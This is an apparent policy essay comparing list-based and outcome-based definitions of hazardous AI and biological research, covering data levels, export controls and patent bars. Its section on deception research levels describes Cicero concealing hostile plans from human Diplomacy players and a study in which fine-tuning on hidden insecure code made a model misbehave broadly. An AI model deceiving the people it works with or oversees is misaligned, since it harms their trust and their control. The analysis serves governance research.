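At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a secure computing system. They would run their code on the data there and could take out only results that had passed a check.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, excluded certain viral data from training, and both models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the people who proposed the data levels later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions improved. Excluding data may therefore not limit a model for long if its files are public, because other people can train it on the missing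 data.

The levels depend on the assumption that a model will usually need data about what viruses do, as well as their gene sequences, to learn the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be true but say it needs more testing. They note that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce. If models can learn the most worrying abilities from sequences, which are mostly at level 1, the levels will need revising.

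The scheme also covers only viruses. Data on the anthrax bacterium or botulinum toxin, both on every federal agent list since 2012, would fall at level 0. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent pandemics, but the levels would cover too little if officials used them to replace the wider DURC rules.

The levels have a smaller gap for barn fever. Transmissibility first appears at level 3, for virus families likely to infect people. Data on how barn fever spreads between herds might therefore stay at level 1, although one of the example data types for level 2 is broad enough to include it.

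Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticise the DURC policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define each of levels 1 to 4. They answer that the levels are a first draft, which an independent Pathogen Data Board would turn into objective rules specifying the virus families, types of data and quantities covered. If the board succeeded, experts would judge the likely effects in advance and researchers would check their data against a list, much as laboratories do with select agents.

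The proposal is designed to avoid other weaknesses of the funding policies. It would bind all scientists, whether or not they take federal money, set a deadline for decisions, and let scientists appeal. It would cover only newly created data, and officials would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, combine the data levels with the capabilities of concern. They propose a review of risks and benefits before anyone builds a biological model, if either of these conditions applies:

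- developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern;
- developers plan to train it on data from levels 1 to 4.

The capability condition is easiest to apply to a model built for one purpose. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEScape, a model built to predict viral mutations that can escape immunity. Reviewers could have identified that ability from the proposal. A broad model's abilities are harder to predict, so the data condition is more useful there because it takes less judgement.

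The data condition could, however, apply to many projects. Level 1 includes sequences from viruses that infect plants and insects, and any amount of such data would trigger a review. Hanke and colleagues expect reviews to affect only a small fraction of biological models. Whether they are right may depend on whether the condition covers the large amount of viral data already public, since Bloomfield and colleagues designed their controls for new data.

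Review before training would help because few biological models have safeguards against misuse, and developers cannot recall a model's files once they release them. Hanke and colleagues cite a report on more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5 percent of which had any safeguards. The proposed reviews would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory if they proved workable. The federal policy that followed in July 2026 adopted neither condition.

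### The seven categories rewritten for language models

The schemes for biological AI models can keep the outcomes defined for biology because the feared harm is still a disease. Language models, which generate text and computer code, can also do harm unrelated to biology. Even so, *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes an AI counterpart for each of the seven categories that NSABB proposed in 2007.

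| NSABB category | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Enhances harmful consequences | People can use models for persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity | Models outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking, and insert errors that are hard to spot |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, without robust means of control |
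| Increases stability, transmissibility or dissemination | Models help disguise malicious code or intent, and produce harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Alters host range or tropism | Models are cheap to copy and use, so more people can misuse them |
| Enhances a population's susceptibility | Society comes to depend on models, and trust in sources of information erodes |
| Generates a novel agent or re-creates an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm, or apply known harms in new ways |

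Parts of this mapping describe results that evaluators could test. For the first category, they could compare how many people believe a false claim when a person writes it and when a model does. For the fourth, they could check whether security software still recognises malicious code after a model rewrites it.

In biology, the host range category covers which hosts an organism can infect, which a laboratory can observe. For AI, Grinbaum and Adomaitis replace this with the cost of using a model and the number of people who could misuse it. An evaluator can measure cost, but a low cost isn't a harmful outcome. Almost any research that makes AI more efficient would fit the category, including work on a model that translates recipes.

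The entry on susceptibility is even harder for a reviewer to test, because it describes how whole professions and societies might come to rely on AI over many years. A reviewer can't attribute that change to one project, and no experiment on one model would show whether it had happened.

The mapping also fails to separate dangerous projects from the rest. The Fink committee wanted a short list of categories that would direct reviewers to a small share of biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models and generative AI in general can count as DURC. A category that covers nearly the whole field doesn't help reviewers choose which projects to examine.

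They would probably answer that their main aim was not to sort projects. They do not want to prohibit the research, and they see "symbolic and political value" in treating language models as DURC because it would make politicians and the public take the risks seriously. Breadth matters less for that purpose. They also recommend more specific measures, including standard tests for deliberate abuse and independent attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.

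They acknowledge several limits of the comparison. Private companies pay for most work on language models, so the usual threat of withdrawing a government grant has little effect. The benefits of a general-purpose model are hard to weigh because nobody designed it to solve a specific problem. They also complain that working researchers could hardly apply earlier biology guidance that called for considering scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

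### Four levels for research on deceptive AI

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) covers a narrower subject, research that creates or studies deceptive AI systems. The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive systems from the market but exempts research on them. Starace and colleagues propose four Deception Research Levels to cover that research, modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how securely a laboratory must contain an organism.

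A project falls within the scheme if its system deceives, meaning that it intentionally causes someone to accept a false claim while not acting as though the claim were true. "Intentionally" here refers to how the system behaves, so reviewers do not have to decide whether it has beliefs.

Reviewers then score the possible results of misuse from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- how many of five ethical principles, such as autonomy and justice, the misuse could violate;
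- how severe the harm could be;
- whether anyone could reverse it;
- how many people it could affect;
- whether it would fall on people less able to protect themselves.

A project's highest single score sets its level, so a project with four scores of 1 and one score of 3 is at level 3. This rule is the reverse of the combined test in the DURC policies, and it makes the scheme broader. Starace and colleagues chose it so that one serious danger would not be missed because the average score was low, but it also means that a project can face heavy duties because of one doubtful score.

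One of the eight cases that Starace and colleagues assess is Cicero, an AI agent from Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. It played 40 games online against 82 people who were not told that it was an AI. Its developers trained it to be largely honest, but they also filtered out messages that would reveal its hostile plans. The remaining messages could leave a partner expecting cooperation when Cicero was about to attack. Starace and colleagues scored it 2 on every dimension, which puts it at level 2. They would require measures such as restricting access to the code and choosing carefully which details to publish.

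They admit that nobody applying the scheme in advance would have flagged Cicero, because its developers neither wanted nor expected it to deceive. The Australian mousepox study raised a similar problem in biology.

Another case is a study by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The model then began to behave badly in areas unrelated to code. Starace and colleagues scored the study as follows:

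| Dimension | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | 3 | Does no good, causes deliberate harm and conceals it |
| Severity | 2 | Programmers can usually repair the flaws |
| Reversibility | 2 | Leaked data may be lost for good, but organisations can limit the damage |
| Scale | 1 | Each user would have to put the code into service |
| Vulnerability | 2 | Novice programmers are less likely to notice the flaws |

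The study is at level 3 only because of its score for ethical principles. At that level, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deceptive system, register the project with their institution and get an outside review before publication. If a reviewer had scored the principles at 2, the study would have been at level 2 and none of these requirements would have applied. I expect reviewers to disagree most about this score, because counting violated principles is more abstract than estimating how many people a system could affect.

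The eight cases can't show how often that would happen, because the people who designed the scheme also scored them. Even they found the written dimensions insufficient for borderline projects. Two of them discovered that they had each been using an unwritten criterion, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". The designers now advise reviewers to consider, in close cases, whether a deceptive technique would work outside the laboratory.

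This scheme comes closest to classifying an AI method. In scoring Cicero, Starace and colleagues distinguished the finished agent, which is of little use outside Diplomacy, from the training approach, which someone could adapt to deceive people elsewhere. They still judge a method by what it could lead to rather than keeping a list of forbidden techniques.

### Thresholds for general-purpose models

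Governments and companies have also written outcome definitions for large general-purpose AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model". As Pannu and colleagues describe the order, it concerned models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (internal values adjusted during training) and performed well on many tasks. A particular worry was that such a model could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

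The definition therefore classified models by both size and capability. A developer can count a model's parameters as easily as a laboratory manager can check a stock list, but someone has to test or predict whether the model would help a non-expert make a weapon.

The order required developers to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences to the Commerce Department if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. This threshold was easy to apply but measured only the scale of the training. It would have excluded a small model built for one hazardous purpose and could have included a large one that only classified harmless plants. Developers have since built genome models above the threshold, but the reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

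AI companies set their own thresholds. Pannu and colleagues quote an early version of OpenAI's, under which a model could reach the "critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". They also describe an early Anthropic threshold that depended on how much better a model did than Google searches alone on a set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic did not publish the questions. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

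Pannu and colleagues thought OpenAI's early wording had begun to move towards testing biological capabilities, whereas Anthropic's test seemed to cover only the development of bioweapons. Without the test questions, outsiders could not check whether a model had reached Anthropic's threshold.

The companies make the first judgement about their own work, as investigators do under the DURC policies. Their thresholds apply to trained models, not the methods used to produce them, so a developer could use the same training technique to build one model above a threshold and another below it.

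## Would a list of methods or a list of outcomes better identify hazardous AI methods?

Outcome categories would probably identify more hazardous AI methods than a list would, but with many more false alarms. Agent lists are useful in biology largely because a laboratory can usually name the organisms it has. AI developers have no comparable names for most of what they do, so a list of AI methods would lack much of the clarity that justifies having one.

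How much a list would lose depends on whether it names techniques, kinds of training data, trained models or fields of application.

### What would take the place of the organism?

A list of techniques could cover a great deal of harmless work, although it is the obvious choice when the aim is to identify methods. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results, to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots, and a rule that listed it would apply to all of that work. Regulators can infer something about the danger of the anthrax bacterium from its name, whoever holds it, but they can infer almost nothing about the danger of an AI project from the fact that it uses reinforcement learning.

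Training data is a closer match to the organism, because an inspector can examine a set of files and find out where they came from. This idea underlies the five data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for viruses. They note that more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls to keep AI from being used for purposes such as bioweapons. Data controls work best when a dangerous ability depends on data that few people have. They would do little to prevent deception, because anyone can write examples of deceptive answers, or software attacks, because so much flawed code is public.

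A trained model is also a definite thing, and an inspector can recognise an exact copy. But a little further training produces a different file with nearly the same abilities. Regulators would have to decide how much a copy must change before it stops being the listed model, much as a SARS researcher would have had to decide which related strains to register. A list of models also comes too late to govern a new method, because the model exists only after someone has used the method.

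A reviewer can usually tell the field of application from the first page of a proposal, but a field is too broad to separate hazardous work from the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses field of application as a criterion in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The treaty would permit research on particular applications, provided that it does not advance general abilities. That suits the treaty's purpose, but one of the fields it encourages is drug discovery, where a model's knowledge of toxicity could be misused.

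### Why AI techniques lack stable names

Biologists sometimes rename an organism, but the organism stays the same, and a laboratory can compare a sample with known strains. AI developers, however, alter a technique from one project to the next, combine it with other procedures and name it as they like. Two teams may use the same name for different procedures or different names for the same procedure, and no laboratory test can settle which name is right.

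Broader classes of AI system also lack clear boundaries. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) divides scientific AI into four classes, from assistants that work under close human direction to systems that form and test their own hypotheses. He acknowledges that the classes overlap.

US export officials have already tried to list AI technologies by name. In November 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), lists 11 kinds of AI, but not all of them are methods. Reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms are techniques, computer vision and speech processing are applications, and AI chipsets are products. The entry on voice cloning and deepfakes comes close to describing an outcome. Officials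 offered these as general categories in which to look for specific technologies, and did not propose to control them all.

A later interim rule was much narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a licence to export, to any country except Canada, software specially designed for training a "deep convolutional neural network", a type of layered network often used to recognise objects in images. The network had to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, and the software had to have certain features, including a graphical interface. This was a combined test of sorts, since it paired a named technique with a use.

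Companies still struggled to tell whether the rule covered them. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, a statement from SPIE, a professional society for optics and photonics, criticizes the rule for leaving several key terms undefined, including "deep convolutional neural network" itself. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that the chair of one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees said such terms "desperately need" defining.

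The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) describes the software as an emerging technology and records a one-year extension of the control in 2021. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* reports a further extension through January 5, 2023. Other kinds of network can also analyse images. Read literally, the rule would not have covered a supplier that switched to one of them, even if the new software was just as useful to a foreign army.

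Export controls are an imperfect precedent for a safety rule. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that "dual use" can refer either to civilian and military uses or to benefits and harms, and export officials use the first sense. But a safety rule would have the same problem of definition, because people who have to obey a list need to know what each name covers.

An inspector would also have less to look for in AI research than in a pathogen laboratory, which has freezers, shipments and containment rooms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new algorithms used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had created about half of them with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small.

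### Three sample rules and five methods

Three short rules, written for this comparison, show how each approach might work:

- Method list: the rule covers any project that trains a model on data from viruses that infect people, trains a model to deceive, or trains a model to find security flaws in software.
- Outcome category: the rule covers any project whose method is reasonably anticipated to give substantial new help to someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon, attack widely used software, or build AI that deceives the people overseeing it. Misuse must also be capable of causing significant public harm.
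- Combined test: the rule covers a project only if it meets both definitions.

The outcomes on weapons and software are adapted from President Biden's 2023 executive order. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) relied on the same order because there was no standard definition of a "dual-use" AI capability. "Reasonably anticipated" means the same as in the 2024 biology policy.

In the table, "open" again means that reasonable reviewers could reach different answers.

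| AI method | Method list | Outcome category | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general improvement in training | Does not apply | Open: helps a little with every outcome, perhaps not substantially with any | Does not apply |
| A biological model trained on human-virus data | Applies | Open: depends on whether the model could help someone make a virus more dangerous | Open, for the same reason |
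| A drug-design model that scores toxicity | Does not apply | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Training a model to deceive so that researchers can study deception | Applies | Open: the effect is intended, but misuse might do little harm | Open, for the same reason |
| Training a model to find software vulnerabilities | Applies | Probably applies | Probably applies |

The drug-design model is the clearest example of how the list fails. People who wrote the list with viruses, deception and hacking in mind could easily have thought of drug design as ordinary medicine. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risks, describes a demonstration in which AI systems generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. Most of the compounds and their main ingredients were too new to be on any government watch-list. A rule based on names could therefore have missed both the method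 and the compounds it produced.

Regulators could add toxicity scoring to the list after such a demonstration, but the new entry would cover much routine drug development, because drug companies need to know whether a compound is poisonous.

A hospital might want a model trained on virus data that only identifies which virus a patient has. The list would cover this model, which is the opposite error, but reviewers applying the outcome category could clear it.

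Two of the three entries on the sample list describe what a model learns to do, so they are already partly outcomes. This is hard to avoid because an entry that named only a technique could cover very different projects. Researchers might make a model deceptive by training it further on chosen examples, and developers use the same technique to make a customer-service chatbot polite. Adding deception to the entry would exclude the chatbot, but then both parts of the combined test would check for nearly the same thing.

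### An illustration with invented error rates

Nobody appears to have measured how often either kind of rule would misclassify AI methods. The figures below are invented to show how the errors could add up.

Suppose regulators must classify 10,000 AI methods, of which 20 are hazardous and 9,980 are harmless. The list identifies 60 percent of the hazardous methods and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. The outcome category identifies 90 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent.

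| Rule | Hazardous methods found | Hazardous methods missed | Harmless methods flagged | Share of flagged methods that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method list | 12 | 8 | About 50 | 19% |
| Outcome category | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3% |
| Combined test, if errors are independent | About 11 | About 9 | 2 or 3 | 81% |

Harmless methods outnumber hazardous ones by 499 to 1, so most of the methods the outcome category flags are harmless, even though it flags only 5 percent of harmless methods.

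Replacing the list with the outcome category would identify six more hazardous methods but also flag about 449 more harmless ones, or roughly 75 false alarms for each additional hazardous method. This could be worthwhile if a flag led to a short conversation with a reviewer. The false alarms would do far more harm if a flag stopped the work for a year, as NIH's pause on biology grants did.

The combined test looks impressive because about four in five of the methods it flags are hazardous. Multiplying the rates gives 10.8 hazardous methods (20 × 0.6 × 0.9) and about 2.5 harmless ones (9,980 × 0.005 × 0.05). Multiplying is correct only if a mistake under one rule doesn't change the chance of a mistake under the other.

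It is doubtful that either list would identify hazardous methods better than the other, because the people who write a list of methods choose its entries by thinking about outcomes. If they wrongly believe that a harmless method helps attackers, reviewers who judge methods by their outcomes may well believe it too, especially if the method has an alarming name. Both rules will also miss a dangerous method that nobody suspects, since it will not be on the list and reviewers will not anticipate its outcome.

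Even without assuming independence, the combined test must miss between eight and ten hazardous methods, because the list misses eight and the outcome category misses two. It could flag anywhere from zero to about 50 harmless methods. At the upper limit, the outcome category would also flag every harmless method on the list, so regulators would conduct outcome reviews without clearing any of them.

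The example also assumes that someone can count AI methods. If a developer changes one step of a training procedure, it is unclear whether the result is a new method or a version of the old one. A regulator would have to answer that question before measuring any of these rates.

### General improvements help with every outcome

Outcome categories are hardest to apply to research that makes AI in general more capable or more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to about a third of its previous amount each year. A method that produced this reduction would help someone build a recipe translator as much as a weapon-design tool, so reviewers could argue that it contributes to every harmful outcome on the list.

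Some people would accept a category that broad. In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, Undheim (2024) hypothesizes that "most, if not all" AI development belongs under the DURC rules. His review of 204 sources found only five papers on the implications of generative AI for synthetic biology, so he had little literature on which to test the idea. The idea also has the same drawback as the categories Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed, which cover nearly all research on language models.

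The usual answer is to require that a method contribute substantially and specifically to a listed harm. Reviewers would ask whether the method helps with that harm much more than it helps with AI in general. Oversight of biology already makes a similar distinction, since cheaper laboratory equipment can help with all seven experiments of concern but is not one of them.

This answer fails if general ability is itself the danger. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues treats progress towards superintelligence as the harmful outcome. It therefore mainly restricts improvements to general-purpose training that would greatly increase AI capabilities or sharply reduce the computing they need, and it exempts many specialised methods. Someone worried mainly about weapons would write nearly the opposite rule, so officials have to decide which of these dangers they want to prevent before they can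 write an outcome category for AI.

### Abilities that nobody anticipated

Even well-informed reviewers may approve a method and later find that it has produced an unexpected ability. Scher cites research which found that several of the most important AI innovations have different benefits at small and large scales, so a reviewer who sees only a small experiment might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the method does little.

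*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a model's capabilities and intended uses before research begins, then reviewing them throughout the project. It also proposes setting risk thresholds in advance, so that crossing one leads to a planned response such as restricted access. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained gains in ability, which could also reveal that someone had secretly used a forbidden method.

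Repeated review works well while the developer still controls the model. It resembles the duty in the biology policies to stop and report an unexpected result. But it doesn't help once the developer has published the method or the model's files. It also requires tests for the relevant ability, and reviewers are unlikely to test for something they have not imagined.

A list of methods works even less well for unexpected dangers, because someone has to discover the danger before the method can be added. But regulators can then warn every other developer at once, without asking each of them to predict the danger.

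### Changing the method or its name

If a list names a technique, a developer may escape it by renaming the technique. A good definition would prevent this by covering the procedure whatever its name. But a developer could still change the procedure itself in a way that preserves its harmful use, and the narrower the definition, the smaller that change needs to be.

Regulators could keep revising the list. The draft treaty would create an international body with the power to clarify and change the categories of restricted research, including at researchers' request. This would let researchers find out whether a borderline method is restricted before using it. The body would still need to learn about new methods quickly, and some developers would have good reason not to disclose them.

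The treaty's supporters also suggest listing permitted methods instead of forbidden ones. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers had used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. A developer could not evade this rule by renaming a forbidden method, because the new name would not be on the approved list.

A list of approved methods makes sense for halting progress, but not for picking out a few hazardous methods. If all 10,000 methods in the illustration were new, the rule would stop the 9,980 harmless ones along with the 20 hazardous ones.

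Outcome categories are harder to evade by renaming a method, since the method still does the same thing. Developers could still describe the expected result in reassuring terms, as some biosafety staff feared that biologists would.

### Defensive research

People who defend against an attack often have to reproduce part of it. Security teams look for software flaws so they can fix them, and researchers train deceptive models to learn how to detect deception. An outcome category could cover both activities, even if the people doing them have good motives.

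One response is to exempt defensive work, much as the 2007 biology framework exempted some clinical and agricultural research. But an attacker can claim to be a defender, and sincere work can still produce hazardous results, as the mousepox team's attempt to control a pest did.

A better response is to review projects in the category rather than ban them, as the Fink committee intended. Reviewers could then ask how each project would help defenders. Finding a software flaw can help quickly and directly, because the software's owner can fix it before anyone exploits it. The benefit of studying deceptive models depends on whether the study produces a way to detect deception that works on other systems. Two projects in the same outcome category could therefore deserve different decisions.

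Review would still burden defenders. Scher expects inspectors to pay particular attention to organisations whose legitimate work resembles forbidden research. A safety team studying deception would probably face more checks than a company making general improvements to its models.

### Is biology the right comparison?

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that fields with a history of governing dual-use research, such as biosecurity, offer lessons for controlling AI, and that many AI safety practices are not yet suited to systems that do scientific research. The argument is limited but reasonable. Biologists have spent two decades learning what happens when scientists must predict harmful results, and AI regulators would be unwise to ignore that experience.

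The blog post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects that pathogens attack a fairly well-defined target, the bodies of their hosts, whereas AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, governments and the economy. Biology's outcome lists could be short because a pathogen becomes more dangerous in a limited number of ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment. A list of outcomes that tried to cover every harm from AI would have to be very long or very vague.

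In the comments, one reader objects that pathogens can also attack farms and ecosystems. The post's author replies that other hosts are much like human bodies in this respect. Another commenter makes a more useful objection, that nobody can say whether an analogy is good in general, only whether it supports a particular point. Biology's experience with vague terms and self-assessment probably applies to AI because it concerns how people interpret rules, but the seven biological outcomes transfer less easily.

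The author also argues that biologists have reliable, if expensive, ways to test whether something works, while AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it. This may overstate the contrast, because biologists can't safely test whether an altered virus would cause a pandemic. But the author identifies a difference in incentives that affects self-assessment. Scientists who handle pathogens follow safety rules partly to avoid infecting themselves, and most AI researchers have no comparable personal reason to report a hazardous method.

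*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) offers cryptography as another comparison. Both AI and cryptography consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. The report suggests that the default controls for AI might therefore resemble those once applied to cryptography.

According to Scher and colleagues, US officials listed cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996 and used export rules to hold back their wider development and use by private companies. The listing was harder to evade than the 2020 rule on image software because "cryptography" describes what an algorithm does, so a company could not escape the listing by inventing a new way to encrypt messages. For the same reason, the listing also covered products that protected ordinary people's privacy.

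## Could a patent office apply either kind of definition to AI?

A patent office decides whether an inventor may own a method, which is a narrower job than deciding who may receive a technology, as export officials do, or which projects to pay for, as funders do. Its examiners could probably apply a bar on patenting named AI methods if each entry described a procedure precisely. They would struggle with an outcome-based category because they would have to predict what anyone might do with the method.

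A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must disclose how the invention works. A patent does not give its owner a right to use the invention (American University Law Review, *Patent Law Memo*, 2025).

Biology reviewers can question a scientist, ask for a safer experiment and review the work again as it proceeds. A patent examiner works mainly from a written application, which ends in numbered claims that define what the inventor would own. The examiner can require further information, and the applicant can answer a rejection with evidence, according to Wiki Law School's *MPEP 706*, a copy of part of the US examiners' manual. The US patent office (USPTO) accepts only patents, patent applications and other publications from outsiders, so an unpublished test showing that a method was dangerous would not qualify.

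The examiner then allows or rejects each claim. Examiners cannot make a company secure its model, and their work normally ends once they grant the patent. A biology review covers one project in a known laboratory, while a patent claim applies to everyone who uses the method, at any scale, usually until 20 years after filing.

### The bar on atomic weapon patents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (Title 42 of the U.S. Code) already bars patents on one class of dangerous inventions, those "useful solely" in using nuclear material or atomic energy in an atomic weapon. An invention with other uses can be patented, but the patent gives no rights over its use in atomic weapons. Congress revoked earlier patents on the same terms and promised the owners compensation.

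This bar resembles an outcome category, since it depends on what an invention is for and names no devices. The word "solely" makes it very narrow, as a 1980 appeal showed. An examiner had refused a patent on a fuel pellet for controlled nuclear fusion because such pellets had mainly served weapons research. The patent office's appeal board agreed, relying on a definition of "atomic weapon" that refers to a device's "principal purpose". In *In re Brueckner* (Miller, 1980), the appeal court reversed the decision because the board had ignored "solely". The patent office did not dispute that the pellet had a use outside weapons, and that use was enough to keep it outside the bar. The Department of Energy had also argued against the board's reading.

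A bar on AI methods "useful solely" for causing harm would therefore exclude almost nothing. Even methods for finding software flaws, scoring toxicity or training deceptive models have legitimate uses. Someone who had invented a method with no lawful use would be very unlikely to describe it to the government. The ruling does not settle how an examiner should treat a speculative peaceful use, because no one disputed that the pellet had a peaceful use.

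Congress could choose the board's "principal purpose" test instead. An examiner would then need evidence of how people mostly use a method, which a new method doesn't have. In the fusion case, the board inferred an invention's purpose from the history of its field, and would therefore have denied a patent on energy research.

The rule for inventions with mixed uses would not help much either. It matters for atomic weapons because the only lawful customer in the United States is the government, which can use the invention without the patent owner's permission. If Congress removed patent rights over the use of an AI method in cyberattacks, it would not affect attackers, because they don't seek licences.

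### Secrecy orders

A separate law lets the government keep an invention secret. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the test in OpenJurist's *Title 35* is whether disclosure "might, in the opinion of the head of the interested Government agency," harm national security. If the agency head thinks it might, the head of the patent office must order secrecy and withhold both publication and the patent.

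For privately owned inventions, the patent office decides which applications to show to the defence agencies, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *§181 Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. Those agencies, rather than the examiner, then make the security judgement.

The law contains neither a list of technologies nor a set of outcomes, and nothing in the quoted wording would prevent an order on an AI method today. The test also differs from those in the biology policies because officials consider whether publishing the invention could do harm, which may be easier to judge than every way someone might use it.

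According to FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a secrecy order in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, but the patent office may lift it if the agencies no longer consider disclosure harmful.

Because the law is this flexible, inventors can't check in advance whether it will affect them, whereas a laboratory can check the select agent list. An order on a patent application also comes too late if the research team has already posted its method online.

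### Harm as a ground for refusal in Europe and China

European examiners can refuse a patent if commercial use of the invention would be contrary to morality or *ordre public* (public order). *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (Wernick, 2024) considers whether this rule should exclude AI systems that governments could use to oppress people. The rule does not exclude most such systems, because the European examination guidelines do not allow a refusal for possible abuse if the invention also has an acceptable use. In practice, this is close to the American "solely" requirement.

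China has gone further. Its revised guidelines, in force since January 1, 2026, tell examiners to refuse an AI patent if the way the system collects data, manages labels, sets rules or makes recommendations breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates two examples of refusals:

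- a shop display that recognises customers' faces to learn which mattresses they prefer, without their knowledge;
- a model for self-driving cars that uses pedestrians' age and gender in deciding whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable.

A patent office can therefore apply a harm test to AI, at least in principle. But in both examples the application itself describes the objectionable feature, whereas a rule on hazardous methods would require the examiner to predict that someone else will misuse a method that looks harmless.

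Applicants can also prepare for the Chinese test. Xu (2026), in *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*, advises them to describe how users consent to data collection and to avoid labels that could be discriminatory. An examiner working from the application would find it hard to tell whether following this advice had improved the system or only its description.

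### One claim under two bars

Suppose a company claims this invented method:

> This method trains a model to test software. The model supplies inputs to a program, receives a reward when an input makes the program fail, and learns to cause failures more often.

A patent bar based on named methods might exclude "training a model to find security flaws in software", which is on the sample list in the previous section. A bar based on outcomes might exclude any method "reasonably anticipated", in the 2024 biology policy's sense, to give substantial new help to someone who wants to attack widely used software.

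| | Named-method bar | Outcome bar |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner must decide | Whether making a program fail counts as finding a security flaw | Whether experts would expect the method to help attackers much more than existing tools do |
| Evidence needed | The claim, the rest of the application and technical reference works | Tests on well-defended software, comparisons with other tools, and expert opinion on misuse |
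| How the applicant could contest it | Argue that most failures are ordinary bugs | Argue that existing tools do as much, or that the results came from small practice programs |
| How the applicant could avoid it | Exclude security flaws from the claim, or replace the reward with another procedure | Leave worrying results out of the application |

Patent examiners have the skills to apply a bar on named methods. In another example from the Chinese guidelines, an applicant claims a way of training a model to count ships in images. The examiner finds that the steps match a known method for counting fruit on trees and rejects the claim as uninventive. An examiner who can make that comparison could also recognise a listed method under a new name.

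A method's steps may be the same whether the model looks for crashes in a video game or in a hospital's network. A list entry that names only the steps covers both uses. If the entry also names a purpose, an applicant can avoid it by stating a different one. An applicant who narrows a claim to avoid the bar gives up some ownership but can still use the broader method.

Under the outcome bar, the examiner would have to predict how well the method will work on models larger than those the applicant has tried, and what other people will combine it with. Wernick points out that examiners judge whether an invention is new as of its filing date, but would have to judge its harm by predicting its commercial use. Wernick adds that surveillance systems combine many patented and unpatented parts, so an examiner may learn little about the danger of the whole system from a single application. The same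 is probably true of many AI methods.

The applicant's own arguments could help the examiner a little. To get a patent, a company has to show that its method is a real advance, but to avoid the outcome bar, it may want to say that the method adds little to what attackers already have. Both claims can be true if the advance mainly helps defenders, though an examiner could reasonably ask for evidence.

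The result may then depend on who has the burden of proof. In the fusion case, the patent office's lawyer argued that the examiner had made an initial case about the pellet's purpose and that the inventor had failed to rebut it. Few claims on software testing would survive if an AI applicant had to prove that no expert would expect serious misuse, but most would survive if the examiner had to prove that an expert would expect it.

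### What a refusal would change

Refusing a patent does not stop anyone from using the method, and can make it easier to use because nobody has the right to exclude others. Wernick gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who sought a patent on the atomic bomb to keep others from using it. The owner of a patent on a dual-use AI method could likewise refuse to license it to customers who seemed likely to misuse it, although this would restrain only those who respect patents.

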